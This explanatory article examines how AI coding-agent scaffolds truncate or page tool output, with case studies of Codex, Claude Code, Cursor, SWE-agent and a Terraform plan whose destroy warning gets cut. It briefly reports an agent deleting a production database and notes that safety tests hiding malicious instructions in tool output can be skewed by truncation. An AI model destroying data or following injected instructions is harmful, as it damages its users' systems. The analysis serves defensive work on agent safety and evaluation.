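# How cutting and paging tool output can hide safety-relevant evidence from AI agents

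## How a tool's output is cut before the model reads it

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. The model itself only writes text. A program around it, called the *scaffold* (or, in many papers, the harness), runs the commands, opens the files and fetches the web pages that the model requests, then returns the tools' output. The scaffold also controls how much of that output the model sees. Output can run to thousands of lines, and many scaffolds pass on only part of it, either by dropping whatever exceeds a fixed limit or by splitting the output into pages and delivering the first. The model then continues without seeing any warning in the part that was left out.

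### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold builds a prompt from its own instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a request to run `ls` to list a directory. After a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use this plain loop as their main control structure and several others run it inside a larger workflow.

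The phrase "appends the output" leaves out a step. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) describes how the scaffold turns a tool's output into text and then fits that text inside a budget, all before the model reads any of it. The *tool result* is the text that the scaffold then gives the model. It may be far shorter than what the tool produced, and it is all the model sees of that run of the tool.

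### Why scaffolds set limits

Models process text in *tokens*, which are often short words or parts of words. A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, and Bolin notes that this includes the model's reply. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls while working on a single request, and every result stays in the conversation. Mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold in Rombaut's sample, does nothing to manage this growth and crashes when the conversation outgrows the window.

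Tool output is also cut to reduce how much text the model has to process. The scaffold resends the whole conversation at every call, so the model processes each tool result again at every later step. A 15,000-token log adds 300,000 tokens of input over the next 20 calls. The total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Providers reduce the computation with prompt caching, which reuses earlier computation as long as the beginning of the prompt has not changed. According to Bolin, cache hits make computation grow linearly instead. But cached text still takes up room in the context window.

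A scaffold usually cannot determine how long an output will be until the tool has run. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) uses a water-chemistry simulator whose reports reach 846,800 characters. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions drawn largely from building one scaffold, Joshi (2026) sets the rule that every scaffold must limit the size of tool results and keep the full output retrievable. A scaffold can easily limit the results without making the rest retrievable.

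Output can be cut even when the context window has plenty of room, because a typical limit is fixed and applies to each result separately. Sehgal and colleagues recorded heavy cutting in an agent whose window was almost empty.

### Kinds of cut

*Truncation* means dropping part of a tool's output because it exceeds a fixed limit. A *head cut* keeps only the beginning, a *tail cut* keeps only the end, and a *head-and-tail cut* keeps both ends and drops the middle. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) defines the head-and-tail cut formally. Let y be the output, |y| its length and B the limit. If |y| ≤ B, the model receives y unchanged. If |y| > B, it receives head(y), then a notice n, then tail(y). The notice gives the full size of the output and the path of a file that holds all of it.

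The notice n is a *truncation marker*, a note in the tool result that text is missing, sometimes with the amount. The file is a *spill file*, where the scaffold stores the full output while giving the model a preview or a pointer. According to Joshi, plain truncation is simple but loses the rest of the output, while saving to a file keeps everything but requires the model to fetch the remainder itself.

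Some scaffolds add *recovery guidance*, an instruction beside the marker on how to get the missing text. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which this guidance depends on what the agent can do. The guidance tells agents that can start helper agents to delegate the reading, and tells other agents to search the file and read it in portions. The designers did this because agents otherwise attempted recovery steps for which they had no tool.

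With *pagination*, the scaffold keeps all the output but delivers it in portions, and the agent must request each one after the first. A *structure-aware cut* removes whole records or lines and leaves the rest readable. Cutting at a character count can split a word or leave a data file that no program can parse.

### Produced, delivered, noticed, acted on

Suppose a tool can print a warning that the next step will delete data. That warning is *safety-relevant evidence*, meaning text that would give a careful agent reason to stop, ask or act differently before causing harm. It can prevent harm only if the tool prints it, the scaffold delivers it to the model, the model notices it among everything else in the prompt, and the agent acts on it.

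Zhang and colleagues measured a close parallel for correct answers. Their simulator always returns the same output for the same input, so they could rerun every input file the agents had written and look for the point of failure. They measured three rates: build (p), how often the simulation printed the correct value; exposure (s), how often that value, once printed, reached the agent in a tool result; and closure (c), how often the agent answered with the value once it had received it. Accuracy therefore equals p × s × c plus the share of answers that were correct although the agent never saw the value. Closure covers both noticing the value and acting on it.

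The same bookkeeping works for a warning. The share of runs in which an agent heeds it is

P(produced) × P(delivered, if produced) × P(noticed, if delivered) × P(acted on, if noticed),

plus the runs in which the agent stops for some other reason. Truncation acts on the second factor and sets it to zero for the copy it removes. Training a model to be cautious, or to check and correct its own work, raises the third and fourth factors, and no value of those makes up for a zero in the second.

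*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a study of how attackers can exploit an agent's caution, includes a prompt that tells the agent to "actively look for any sign of risk" before any consequential action. The prompt lists warnings, holds and flags as examples and requires the agent to stop if it finds one. This works only if the warning reaches the agent. If truncation has removed it, an agent that follows the instruction faithfully will find no warning and have no reason from that search to stop. The prompt also tells the agent to ask when it is uncertain whether an action is safe. A truncation marker could help here, because knowing that output is missing gives the agent a reason to be uncertain.

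So training can shape how an agent responds to a visible gap, but not how it responds to the removed text itself. *TurnCost* (2026), an analysis of coding agents' runs, found that the agent's next action was a narrower query in about three-quarters of cases when the truncation marker included recovery guidance, and in fewer than half when it did not. The agent may also have a *second route* to a fact that was cut, such as another command that prints it or a colleague's note in the configuration that mentions it.

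Evidence that reaches the model can still be lost later, when the scaffold shortens the conversation to make room. OpenCode, another agent in Rombaut's sample, replaces tool outputs older than the most recent 40,000 tokens with markers. This loss is milder in one respect, because the model has had at least one chance to read the text.

Output lost before it reaches the model is also hard to detect afterwards. A run log usually records what the model received, so, as Sehgal and colleagues point out, nobody can use it to find what was lost earlier. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared tool output limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes, but its records kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result. Nobody could therefore tell whether the smaller limit had ever cut anything, and the paper reports the comparison as inconclusive.

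Most of the available measurements concern evidence that an agent needed for its task, such as the name of a faulty process. Inferring that warnings are lost in the same way takes only a small step, because cutting by position removes lines regardless of what they contain. But this inference cannot be used to estimate how often an agent has done damage because a warning was cut.

### A constructed example: the 1,400-line plan

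This example uses invented numbers but a real tool, HashiCorp's Terraform, which sets up servers, networks and databases from configuration files. An agent has to update a company's systems to match an edited configuration. It first runs `terraform plan`. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, this previews the changes without making any, so that a user can check them before running `terraform apply`.

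The plan is 1,400 lines long. Line 620 is the warning:

`# aws_db_instance.production must be replaced`

The next line opens with `-/+`, which is the sign for a replacement in HashiCorp's *Recreate resources overview*. By default, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform carries out a replacement by destroying the existing object and then creating a new one. For a production database that means losing the live data unless a backup exists. The plan ends with line 1,400:

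`Plan: 38 to add, 112 to change, 1 to destroy.`

An edit that looks harmless can have this effect. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a user added one setting to encrypt a database and found that the plan would destroy it. Terraform rejects such a plan with an error if its `prevent_destroy` setting is on; the example assumes it is off. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports the loss of 2.5 years of records after a developer let an agent run Terraform commands. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. The article does not attribute the loss to truncated output.

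Here is what the model receives under four simple designs.

| Design | Lines delivered | Line 620, naming the database | Line 1,400, with "1 to destroy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head cut, 256 lines | 1–256 | missing | missing |
| Tail cut, 256 lines | 1,145–1,400 | missing | present |
| Head-and-tail cut, 128 + 128 lines | 1–128 and 1,273–1,400 | missing | present |
| Pages of 100 lines | 1–100 at first | on page 7 | on page 14 |

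Each of the three cuts omits 1,144 lines, or 82% of the plan. All three remove whole lines, so the remaining text is readable, but none of them keeps the warning on line 620. A moderately larger limit would not help. A head cut would have to keep 620 lines to include the warning, and a tail cut would have to keep 781. A head-and-tail cut with equal halves would need 1,240 lines, or 89% of the plan, because the warning is near the middle.

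The head cut is the worst case here, though with a real plan some evidence might survive even then. Terraform prints a key to its symbols above the list of changes, and in the sample output in HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle*, the key lists only the kinds of change in that plan. An entry for replacements could therefore survive, but without the name of any resource. However, Terraform also prints a line for each existing resource before the key, while it checks the current state. In a large system, those lines alone could use up the 256 lines.

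If the output is split into pages, the agent can still reach the warning, but it needs six more requests if it reads in order. An agent that stops after the first page knows no more about the database than it would after a head cut.

The tail cut and the head-and-tail cut both preserve the count, but the count does not identify what Terraform will destroy, so it is useful only if the agent investigates further. In HashiCorp's sample, one replaced server and one updated network rule produce the summary "1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy". The replacement is counted as an addition and a destruction, and the word "replace" does not appear in the summary. Among 151 counted operations, "1 to destroy" could refer to a production database or an obsolete firewall rule. The command's exit code does not identify the resource either, because even the detailed version that HashiCorp documents only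 distinguishes plans with changes from plans without any.

Running the plan again alters nothing, so the agent could easily repeat the command and filter its output, but it would have to choose the search term carefully. A search for "destroy" returns the summary line the agent already has and misses line 620, where the word is "replaced".

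## SWE-agent: a file viewer that shows part of a file at a time

SWE-agent, a coding agent that Princeton researchers released in 2024, is an early scaffold that deliberately limits what the model sees. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that models need a different interface from people. A person can skip irrelevant text on a screen, but it can distract a model and make its work worse.

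### The viewer and the search commands

The agent opens a file with the command `open`, which displays at most 100 lines. It can then page through the file with `scroll_down` and `scroll_up`, or jump to any line with `goto`. The viewer also prints the file's total length, along with truncation markers that give the number of lines left out above and below the window. In one example from the paper, a few lines of a 3,093-line file appear between the markers "(400 lines above)" and "(2684 lines below)".

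The search commands return summaries. `search_dir` lists the files that contain a term and counts the matches in each, while `search_file` prints the matching lines of one file. The developers explain in an early SWE-agent README that showing more of the text around each match confused the model. If a search finds more than 50 results, the scaffold withholds all of them and suggests a more specific query, so the agent has to make another call to see any results.

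This cap can hide a warning that the search found. Suppose an agent had saved the 1,400-line Terraform plan to a file and searched it for the heading of every resource Terraform was about to change. The search would match 150 lines, including the production database's heading on line 620, and SWE-agent would show none of them.

As the conversation grows, the scaffold also keeps only the five most recent tool results and replaces each older one with a line such as "Old output omitted (101 lines)". The agent can get around most of these limits by running ordinary Linux commands, such as `cat` to print a whole file.

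### Testing the window and the search

Yang and colleagues tested their choices with ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time. The agent ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, and had to fix the 300 real bugs from Python projects that make up SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the SWE-bench benchmark. A fix counted only if it passed all the tests for that task.

| Interface | Tasks solved |
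|---|---|
| Standard: 100-line window, summarised search, five recent results kept | 18.0% |
| 30-line window | 14.3% |
| Whole file displayed | 12.7% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results one at a time | 12.0% |
| All earlier tool results kept | 15.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo had its highest success rate when the viewer showed 100 lines at a time, a lower rate with 30 lines, and the lowest with the whole file, even though only the whole-file setting hid nothing. The extra text apparently hurt its performance more than seeing every line helped.

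Six runs of the standard interface scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so luck probably does not explain the larger gaps in the table. The gap between the standard search and no special search is only seven tasks, so it deserves less weight.

The best window size also depended on the model. Before the main experiments, the team compared windows of 100 and 200 lines on 37 other tasks. GPT-4 Turbo did better with 100 lines under all four combinations of the other settings. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, did better with 100 lines in two combinations and with 200 in the other two.

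The worst result came from showing search results one at a time, a design the team borrowed from text editors. Each match appeared in the file viewer with some lines around it, and the agent called `next` to see another. When a search had many matches, agents tended to keep calling `next` until they had inspected every one, which could use up their budget or fill the context window. Agents with this design solved fewer tasks than agents with no special search commands.

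Each task had a $4 budget, which typically lasted 30 to 40 steps. An agent that stepped through 50 matches would probably exhaust it before reaching the last one. When the budget ran out, the scaffold submitted whatever edits the agent had already made. Other agents have made the opposite mistake and never requested a second page.

Scrolling caused similar trouble. After reading failed runs, the team added a tip to the prompt telling the agent to reach line 583 with `goto 583` instead of calling `scroll_down` several times. In the recorded runs, agents mostly moved around files by searching. After opening a file, an agent searched within it 35% of the time, started editing 25%, and scrolled to the next page only 18%.

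Runs seem to have failed more often because of wrong fixes or failed edits than because the agent could not find the right code. The team had another model, GPT-4o, sort 248 failed runs by cause. In about half of them, the agent wrote a fix that was wrong or too narrow, and in another 23.4% it got stuck in a series of failed edits. All other causes together, including never opening the right file, made up less than a quarter. In a check of only 15 runs, GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own 87% of the time. The labels also cannot show how many of the wrong fixes would have been right if the agent had read more of the file.

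None of these experiments measured whether agents missed warnings, but the way agents moved through files suggests how they could. If a hypothetical file began with the line "Generated file, do not edit by hand", an agent that opened the file at the top would see the warning. Another agent might run `search_file`, find its term on line 583, and open the file there. Its 100-line window would start at line 484 or later. The viewer would show that there were hundreds of lines above, but not that one of them warned against editing. If the agent then fixed the bug and the tests passed, the benchmark would count the task as solved.

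The finding that whole files hurt GPT-4 Turbo is weak evidence about what a current model can handle. A year later, the SWE-agent developers wrote that more capable models no longer needed many of the special tools. Their newer scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only bash, a standard Linux command line, and the SWE-bench team uses it to compare models under equal conditions. The model chooses how much of a file to print, with commands such as `head` and `sed`.

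### What agents do after a truncation marker

More recent evidence comes from *TurnCost*, in which Kumar and Pandey analysed 600 existing coding-agent runs from a large public collection. The runs used two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands (another open-source coding agent), and two models that anyone can download, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and Minimax-M2.5. There were 150 runs for each combination of scaffold and model. Kumar and Pandey reconstructed what the model had received at each step, calculated what it would have cost, and searched the tool results for truncation markers.

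Truncation markers appeared in 518 of 56,164 tool results, or 0.92%. But the runs averaged more than 90 tool results each, and 367 of the 600 runs had at least one marker, so most of the agents had some output cut.

In 468 of the 518 cases, the marker came with recovery guidance, such as advice to narrow the query with the search command `grep -n`. The agent's next action was a narrower query in 76.9% of these cases, and it ended the run in only one. In the remaining cases, about 107, the agent did something else next. The other 50 markers had no guidance, and the agent narrowed its query after 44.0% of them. No agent repeated the same command after either kind of marker.

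With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 44.0% runs from about 31% to 58%, assuming the cases are independent. That is still well below the rate with guidance. But nobody assigned the guidance at random. Markers with and without guidance may have appeared after different tools, in different scaffolds or on different kinds of output, and any of these differences could account for part of the gap. The data fit the view that guidance helps, but testing it would require a controlled experiment that shows agents the same output with and without guidance.

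The collection's creators intended it as training data, so they excluded runs that hit the maximum number of steps and runs that the scaffold stopped early. They also excluded runs that produced no code change. The data would therefore omit an agent that reread a long log until it ran out of steps, or one that gave up after a cut without changing any code. This selection may partly explain why there was only one ended run among the 468.

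The traces also do not show whether an agent recovered the missing text correctly. A narrower query is counted even if it returns the wrong lines. This gap is probably more serious for warnings than for ordinary task evidence, although the data do not test this. An agent looking for a function can search for its name and tell when it has found it, but it has no search term for a warning it does not expect. An agent that follows advice to use `grep` could then find the lines it wanted and miss the warning, with no sign that the recovery had failed.

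### How much truncation saves

Kumar and Pandey were mainly interested in cost, and their figures suggest that truncation saves less than one might expect because most tool results were already short. The median ranged from 118 to 286 tokens across the four combinations of scaffold and model, and 90% of results were under about 1,300 tokens. Only about the longest 1% were the very long logs that people usually have in mind when they argue for truncation.

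Kumar and Pandey say the typical result was short because the tools are designed to return a region of a file or a list of matches instead of everything. Truncation doesn't explain it, since SWE-agent's default limit was 100,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens, about a hundred times the size of a median result. Tools like the 100-line viewer remove most of the bulk before the scaffold applies any limit.

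Edit commands produced 51.8% of all the tokens in tool results, because the editor shows the agent the changed code. Reading files and running commands produced 43.7%. A scaffold that shortens only command output, where a tool's warnings would usually appear, therefore affects less than half of the text in tool results.

The cost of a run was much more closely related to the number of turns (calls to the model) than to the size of tool results. In a regression on the logarithm of cost, the number of turns alone explained 84% of the variation between runs, while the mean size of tool results explained 4%. Cost grew as the number of turns to the power 1.23, so a run with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much. The longest tenth of runs had a median of 168 turns, compared with 36 for the shortest tenth. These longer runs cost seven times as much, even though their tool results were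 smaller.

This pattern arises partly because a run's cost is calculated by adding up the cost of each turn. The analysis also does not show that an agent could do the same work in fewer turns. After the regression accounted for the number of turns, the size of the results still explained another 10% of the variation.

Prompt caching is a large part of why long results cost so little. If caching works almost perfectly, a provider could serve an average of 98.6% of the input tokens in these runs from its cache. Kumar and Pandey priced cached tokens at a tenth of the price of new ones. Ignoring the cache makes a run look about seven times as expensive as it is and exaggerates the value of cutting text. The gap shrinks when caching is less reliable, to 2.4 times at 75% cache efficiency.

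Kumar and Pandey then calculated what the recorded runs would have cost if the scaffold had truncated every result above some threshold. Truncation would have saved 11% to 19% with thresholds low enough to affect nearly every result, but the saving fell towards zero when only very long results were cut, because there were so few of them. These estimates assume that the agent would have taken the same steps after losing the text, so they leave out any extra calls it would have made to get the text back.

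A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much those calls can matter. Suppose a scaffold removes 1,000 tokens from a result, and the agent has 31 calls left to make. Without the cut, the model would have read those tokens once at full price and 30 times at a tenth of it:

1,000 + 30 × 100 = 4,000

The cut therefore saves the price of 4,000 new tokens. If the agent needs one extra call to recover the missing text when the conversation is 40,000 tokens long, it has to reread the conversation from the cache. Cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, so this costs the same as 4,000 new tokens. That cancels the entire saving, even before adding the cost of the model's query and the answer.

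The result is different for a very long output, such as a 15,000-token log. Removing it under the same conditions saves the cost of 60,000 new tokens, which would pay for about 15 such calls.

Missing evidence can also add more expense than the call needed to recover it, if the agent pursues a wrong approach in the meantime. Rombaut cites a study of three coding agents in which failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones, although that study does not attribute the difference to truncation. On cost alone, there is a reasonable case for cutting the rare enormous log, as long as the agent can retrieve what was cut. The case for cutting results of ordinary length is much weaker, because each cut saves little and the agent may need an extra call to retrieve the missing text.

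## Command output in Codex, Claude Code and Cursor

SWE-agent's default limit of 100,000 characters left most tool results untouched. Widely used commercial coding agents have set much lower limits on shell output, the text that a command prints in a terminal. In 2025, Codex gave its model at most about a tenth of SWE-agent's limit. The companies have changed their rules several times since then, so a figure for one version may not hold for the next.

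### Codex

Codex first used a head cut, which keeps only the start of a command's output. An early version stored output until it reached 10 KB or 256 lines, whichever came first. Output arrives in chunks, and the scaffold threw away the whole chunk that crossed the limit, so nothing remained if the first chunk was too long. When a developer asked for a recursive directory listing, the model received only the marker "[Output truncated: too many lines or bytes]" and an exit code of 0, which means that the command succeeded. OpenAI fixed the bug in a commit (a recorded change to source code) titled *include fractional portion of chunk that exceeds stdout/stderr limit*.

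Codex later switched to a head-and-tail cut. In *codex truncated tool calls* (November 2025), Kellogg relayed Mario Zechner's complaint that since August, Codex had shown the model only the first and last 128 lines of a long output. Zechner thought this explained why the model was slow and went in circles. Kellogg was less sure it mattered much, because GPT-5 tended to read files a few lines at a time in Codex.

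OpenAI may have encouraged that habit in its prompt for GPT-5.1, which described the limit of 10 kilobytes or 256 lines and instructed the model to read files in chunks of at most 250 lines. Developers at OpenAI (2025) were discussing changes to this passage in December. An agent can easily follow such advice when reading a file, because it can choose which lines to print, but it doesn't know in advance how much a build or an installation will print.

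Codex's source code shows that it inserted a marker when it cut output, contrary to one published account. Vaughan (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, wrote that Codex silently drops the end of long output and adds no marker by default. In another post with the same main title, Vaughan described a cut that kept both ends and lost the middle. OpenAI's *Move shell to use truncate_text*, the commit that replaced the 256-line rule, contains both the old code and the new. Both insert a marker, as did the early head cut. The commit appears to date from late 2025, judging by its number in OpenAI's sequence of changes.

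But the old marker could badly understate the loss. The scaffold passed on an output unchanged if it had at most 256 lines and 10,000 bytes. Otherwise it took up to 128 lines from each end, then shortened both pieces until everything fitted into 10,000 bytes. All 256 lines could fit only if they averaged no more than about 39 bytes. If the output had more than 256 lines, the marker gave only the number of lines beyond 256, which did not include anything the byte limit had removed.

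One of OpenAI's tests shows how large the error could be. The test output has 298 lines of about 265 bytes each, and the test checks that the marker reads "[... omitted 42 of 298 lines ...]". Only about 18 complete lines from each end fit into 10,000 bytes, so the model would be missing about 260 lines rather than the 42 given in the marker. An agent might reasonably decide not to run another command just to see 42 lines.

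The new rule sets the limit in tokens. Kellogg had heard that OpenAI avoided this earlier because counting tokens exactly was too slow. The new code avoids exact counting by assuming four bytes per token. In a nearly identical test with 300 lines, the new marker reads "…17423 tokens truncated…", which is about right. The budget in that test is 2,500 tokens, which equals the earlier 10,000 bytes, so with lines of this length the model receives no more text than before. But users can now raise the budget with the `tool_output_token_limit` setting.

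The new marker is easier to miss in one respect, because it sits directly against the text on both sides, which may break off mid-word, while the old marker had its own line. In another of OpenAI's tests, the scaffold shortens a sentence ending in "should be truncated", and the result ends with "…10 tokens truncated… truncated", where the last word is from the original output. The commit includes no measurement of whether models notice either marker.

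A later OpenAI commit, *Add model-controlled truncation for code mode results*, covers a mode in which the model writes a short program that calls tools. The default output budget is 10,000 tokens, but the model can choose a different one. A larger budget can prevent truncation, but the agent normally has to choose it before seeing the output, and has little reason to do so if it expects a routine log.

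The limits could also mislead the person supervising the agent. According to a comment in the old code, client programs still received the full output, and the cap applied only to the model's copy. If the client displayed everything, a user could see a warning and assume the agent had read it too.

### Claude Code

In August 2025, Claude Code also removed the middle of long shell output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*. In January 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.2, which saves large outputs to disk and gives the model a reference to the file.

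The model now gets a path to the rest of a long output only if the command succeeds. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference* as of September 2026, the model receives up to about 30,000 characters of a successful command's output. If the output is longer, the model gets a short preview of the beginning and the path to a saved copy, which it can read or search. If a command fails, the model gets at most about 10,000 characters, with the middle cut from longer output and no path to the rest.

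The excerpt suits debugging, since the error message is usually near the end. The arrangement seems backwards for safety, because a failed command may have changed several things before it stopped, and the agent needs to know which. Suppose a deployment script makes a storage folder public, prints a warning, prints several hundred more lines and then fails for an unrelated reason. The excerpt could easily contain the error but not the warning. To see the whole log, the agent would have to run the script again, which might repeat its effects.

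Claude Code uses a command's exit code to detect failure, but a nonzero code doesn't always mean that something went wrong. Claude Code makes exceptions for some commands, such as `grep` when it finds no match and `diff` when two files differ. `cmp` also compares files but has no exception, so Claude Code counts a difference between them as a failure.

`terraform plan` could run into the same problem. When its optional detailed exit codes are turned on, a successful plan that contains changes exits with code 2. Anthropic's exceptions don't include this case, so Claude Code would presumably treat the plan as a failure. The agent would then get a 10,000-character excerpt instead of a file with the full 1,400-line plan, and would lose access to most of it.

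Claude Code writes a failed command's output to a working file, reads back up to 30,000 characters, and cuts the excerpt from those. Anthropic doesn't specify which 30,000 characters it reads back. If they are the first, the excerpt from a very long build could omit even the final error message.

Users can enlarge this window to 150,000 characters with the variable `BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH`, listed in Anthropic's *Environment variables*. Despite its name, the variable doesn't increase how much of a successful command's output the model receives directly, or lengthen the excerpt it receives from a failed command. A newer setting, `bashOutputMaxChars`, can raise the limit for successful output to as much as 128,000 characters in version 2.1.261 or later.

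Tools from outside developers have a separate cap. Many of them connect to Claude Code through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to other software. Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026) describes an option, added in version 2.1.91, that lets a tool's author raise its cap to as much as 500,000 characters. A large result, such as a full database schema, can then reach the model directly instead of going to a file. The author can probably predict better than the scaffold whether an important warning could appear anywhere in the output. But 500,000 characters is roughly 125,000 tokens, enough to crowd out much of the conversation. The option also doesn't apply to ordinary shell commands.

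Claude Code reads files through a separate tool with its own limit. Earlier versions returned 2,000 lines by default, but Anthropic's October 2026 documentation describes a token limit instead. If a file is too long, the model receives the first page with a "PARTIAL view" notice, which gives the amount delivered and explains how to read more.

The notice also affects editing, because Claude Opus 4.6 and older models must read a file before they can edit it, and a partial view doesn't count. But printing a few lines with `sed -n` or searching the file with `grep` does count, so an agent could pass the check without seeing a warning at the top of the file. Newer models can edit many files without reading them.

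### Cursor

Cursor's command-line version also uses spill files. *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, a user's bug report on the version of 11 June 2026, states that Cursor cut shell output at 20,000 characters but created a spill file only if the output exceeded 40,000. For output between those lengths, the model received 20,000 characters and had no way to retrieve the rest.

A reply on Cursor's forum confirmed the diagnosis. The person who replied had reported the bug internally but could not say when it would be fixed, and nobody had posted a fix in the thread by 28 July 2026.

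Because of this gap, a longer output could be safer than a shorter one. An output of 39,000 characters lost nearly half its text, while one of 41,000 was available in full. At 50 characters a line, the gap covers outputs of 400 to 800 lines.

The reply suggested redirecting a command's output to a file and reading the file afterwards. This works, but the agent has to do it before it knows how long the output will be. If it doesn't, it must run the command again. Rerunning is harmless for `terraform plan` but might be dangerous or impossible for a database migration. The user who reported the bug planned to add the workaround to the agent's instructions for one particular task, which would not protect other tasks.

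### Keeping the beginning or the end

In 2025, Zubiaga and Sloan changed Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, to keep only the first part of a shell command's output. Their source code change, *agent*, limited the result to 8,192 bytes, including the truncation marker. They gave no reason for keeping the beginning, though this is simple to implement because the scaffold can discard the rest as it arrives. Keeping only the beginning loses whatever a command prints last, such as a list of failed tests. Zed partly compensates by reporting the exit code of a failed command, so the agent can still tell that something went wrong.

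The code in that change also appears to have a flaw that could remove text without adding a marker. It reads the command's output once, keeps what it receives, and discards the rest. A single read may return only what the command has printed so far. If a slow command printed one line, paused, and then printed a warning, the scaffold could discard the warning, and it would add no marker because the text it kept was well under the limit.

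Vercel's *Tool Output Design*, a lesson for people building their own agents, recommends the opposite cut, keeping the last 5,000 characters of shell output because failed tests and builds print their errors last. It notes that some commands need the beginning instead. Keeping only the end loses early messages, such as an installer's notice that a package is deprecated (no longer recommended by its developers). If the installation then succeeds, the end of the output may not mention the problem.

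Vercel's reason applies to failures but not to warnings. A fatal error is usually near the end of the output because the program stops there. A program keeps running after a warning, so the warning can appear anywhere in the output.

Vercel also argues that cutting output without a marker is worse than not cutting it, because the model acts on incomplete data as if it were complete. It says the marker should give the amount removed. Its own example for shell output, "... (truncated, showing last 5000 chars)", gives the model only the amount kept, so the missing text could be 50 characters or 500,000.

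Vercel's example also returns only a command's standard output, but many programs print errors and warnings to a separate channel called standard error. Unless the environment combines the two, those messages never reach the model, even if the output is short. Zed's code combines them.

The table applies these rules to the Terraform plan from the constructed example, assuming its 1,400 lines average 50 characters each. The last column gives one kind of warning that each rule can hide.

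| Rule | What the model receives of the plan | Line 620, naming the database | A warning the rule can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, autumn 2025 | About 100 lines from each end | Missing | A permission change in the middle of a log |
| Codex, code mode default | About 400 lines from each end | Missing | The same, in a longer log |
| Claude Code, successful command | A short preview of the beginning | In the spill file | Anything after the preview, unless the agent opens the file |
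| Claude Code, failed command | About 200 lines in total | Missing | A harmful change made well before the failure |
| Cursor, June 2026 | About 400 lines | In the spill file | A warning in the missing part of a 30,000-character log |
| Zed, 2025 | About the first 160 lines | Missing | A late failure message |
| Vercel's example | The last 100 lines | Missing | An early deprecation notice |

None of these rules shows the agent line 620 directly. The marker under the 2025 Codex rule would also give the number of missing lines as 1,144, when about 1,200 were missing. Under the newer Codex rule, a user could include the line by raising the budget to about 15,500 tokens, but they would need to know where the warning was to choose that number.

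A search of the saved plan for changed resources would show more under some of these rules than in SWE-agent, which would show none of the 150 matches. In Claude Code, an agent could run the same search with `grep`, and the results would total roughly 7,500 characters, so the model would see all of them, including the line about the production database. Vercel's search tool would show the first 50 matches and the total. If the changes were spread evenly through the plan, the database would be about the 66th match, and the agent would have to narrow its search to find it.

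### Safety tests under an output limit

Researchers often test agents in scaffolds that also limit output. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, limits the size of tool results by default, but evaluators can change the limit. The results of a safety test run under such a limit reflect both the model and the truncation.

Suppose a tool prints a warning in each of 100 test runs, and the output limit removes it in 40 of them. A model that stops for 90% of the warnings it receives, and for no other reason, would stop in 54 runs. An evaluator might conclude that the model ignores nearly half of all warnings. A second model that stops for 70% would stop in 42 runs, so a real difference of 20 percentage points would appear to be 12. The same thing happens whenever some of the warnings don't reach the model.

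Cutting tool output can also make an agent look safer than it is. Some tests hide a malicious instruction in a tool's output to see whether the agent follows it. If the output limit removes the instruction, the agent passes without having seen it. The same agent might fail in a product that keeps a different part of the output.

Evaluators can separate the two effects by saving each tool's full output alongside the text the model received. They can then identify the runs in which the warning or malicious instruction reached the model, and judge the model's response only in those runs.

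## A fault-diagnosis agent that lost one list of records

Sehgal and colleagues saved the full output of every tool call and the text that the model received, so they could count what their scaffold had removed and test whether the loss led to wrong answers. *Harness or Model?*, whose records lacked the full outputs, recommends that future experiments log the length of each output and every cut.

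The agent in this study diagnoses faults in computer systems. The researchers cause a fault on purpose, for example by limiting how much processor time a service can use, and record a *kernel trace*, a log of what the core of the Linux operating system did meanwhile. The events in such traces include programs' requests to the operating system and switches from one running program to another (*TAAF*, 2026). The agent examines the trace through tools, one of which lists processes and containers (isolated environments in which services run), and has to name the one responsible for the fault.

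### Why one list survived and the other did not

The tools return their results in JSON, a text format for structured data. A JSON result consists of named fields, and brackets mark where each list and record begins and ends. This invented example has two fields, each holding a list:

`{"started":[{"name":"backup"},{"name":"mailer"}],"running":[{"name":"database"}]}`

The text is 81 characters long. A head cut at 40 characters leaves this:

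`{"started":[{"name":"backup"},{"name":"m`

About half the text is gone, including the whole `running` list, but one of the two `started` records is intact. The remaining text is no longer valid JSON, so a program would normally reject all of it. A language model can still read that `backup` started and detect that the text stops too soon, but nothing in the text indicates that a second list came next.

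Sehgal and colleagues' scaffold kept only the first 6,000 characters of each tool result. In their evaluation of 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results (34%), and every cut result became invalid JSON. Because a tool usually writes its fields in the same order, this kind of cut repeatedly removes the same field.

Over 742 calls, the list near the beginning of the cut results reached the model 99.3% of the time, but the list right after it did so only 4.7% of the time, or in about 35 calls.

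The model's context window had plenty of room for both. It held 400,000 tokens, and the largest prompt in any of the 720 runs used about 23,000, or 5.75%.

### The link to wrong answers

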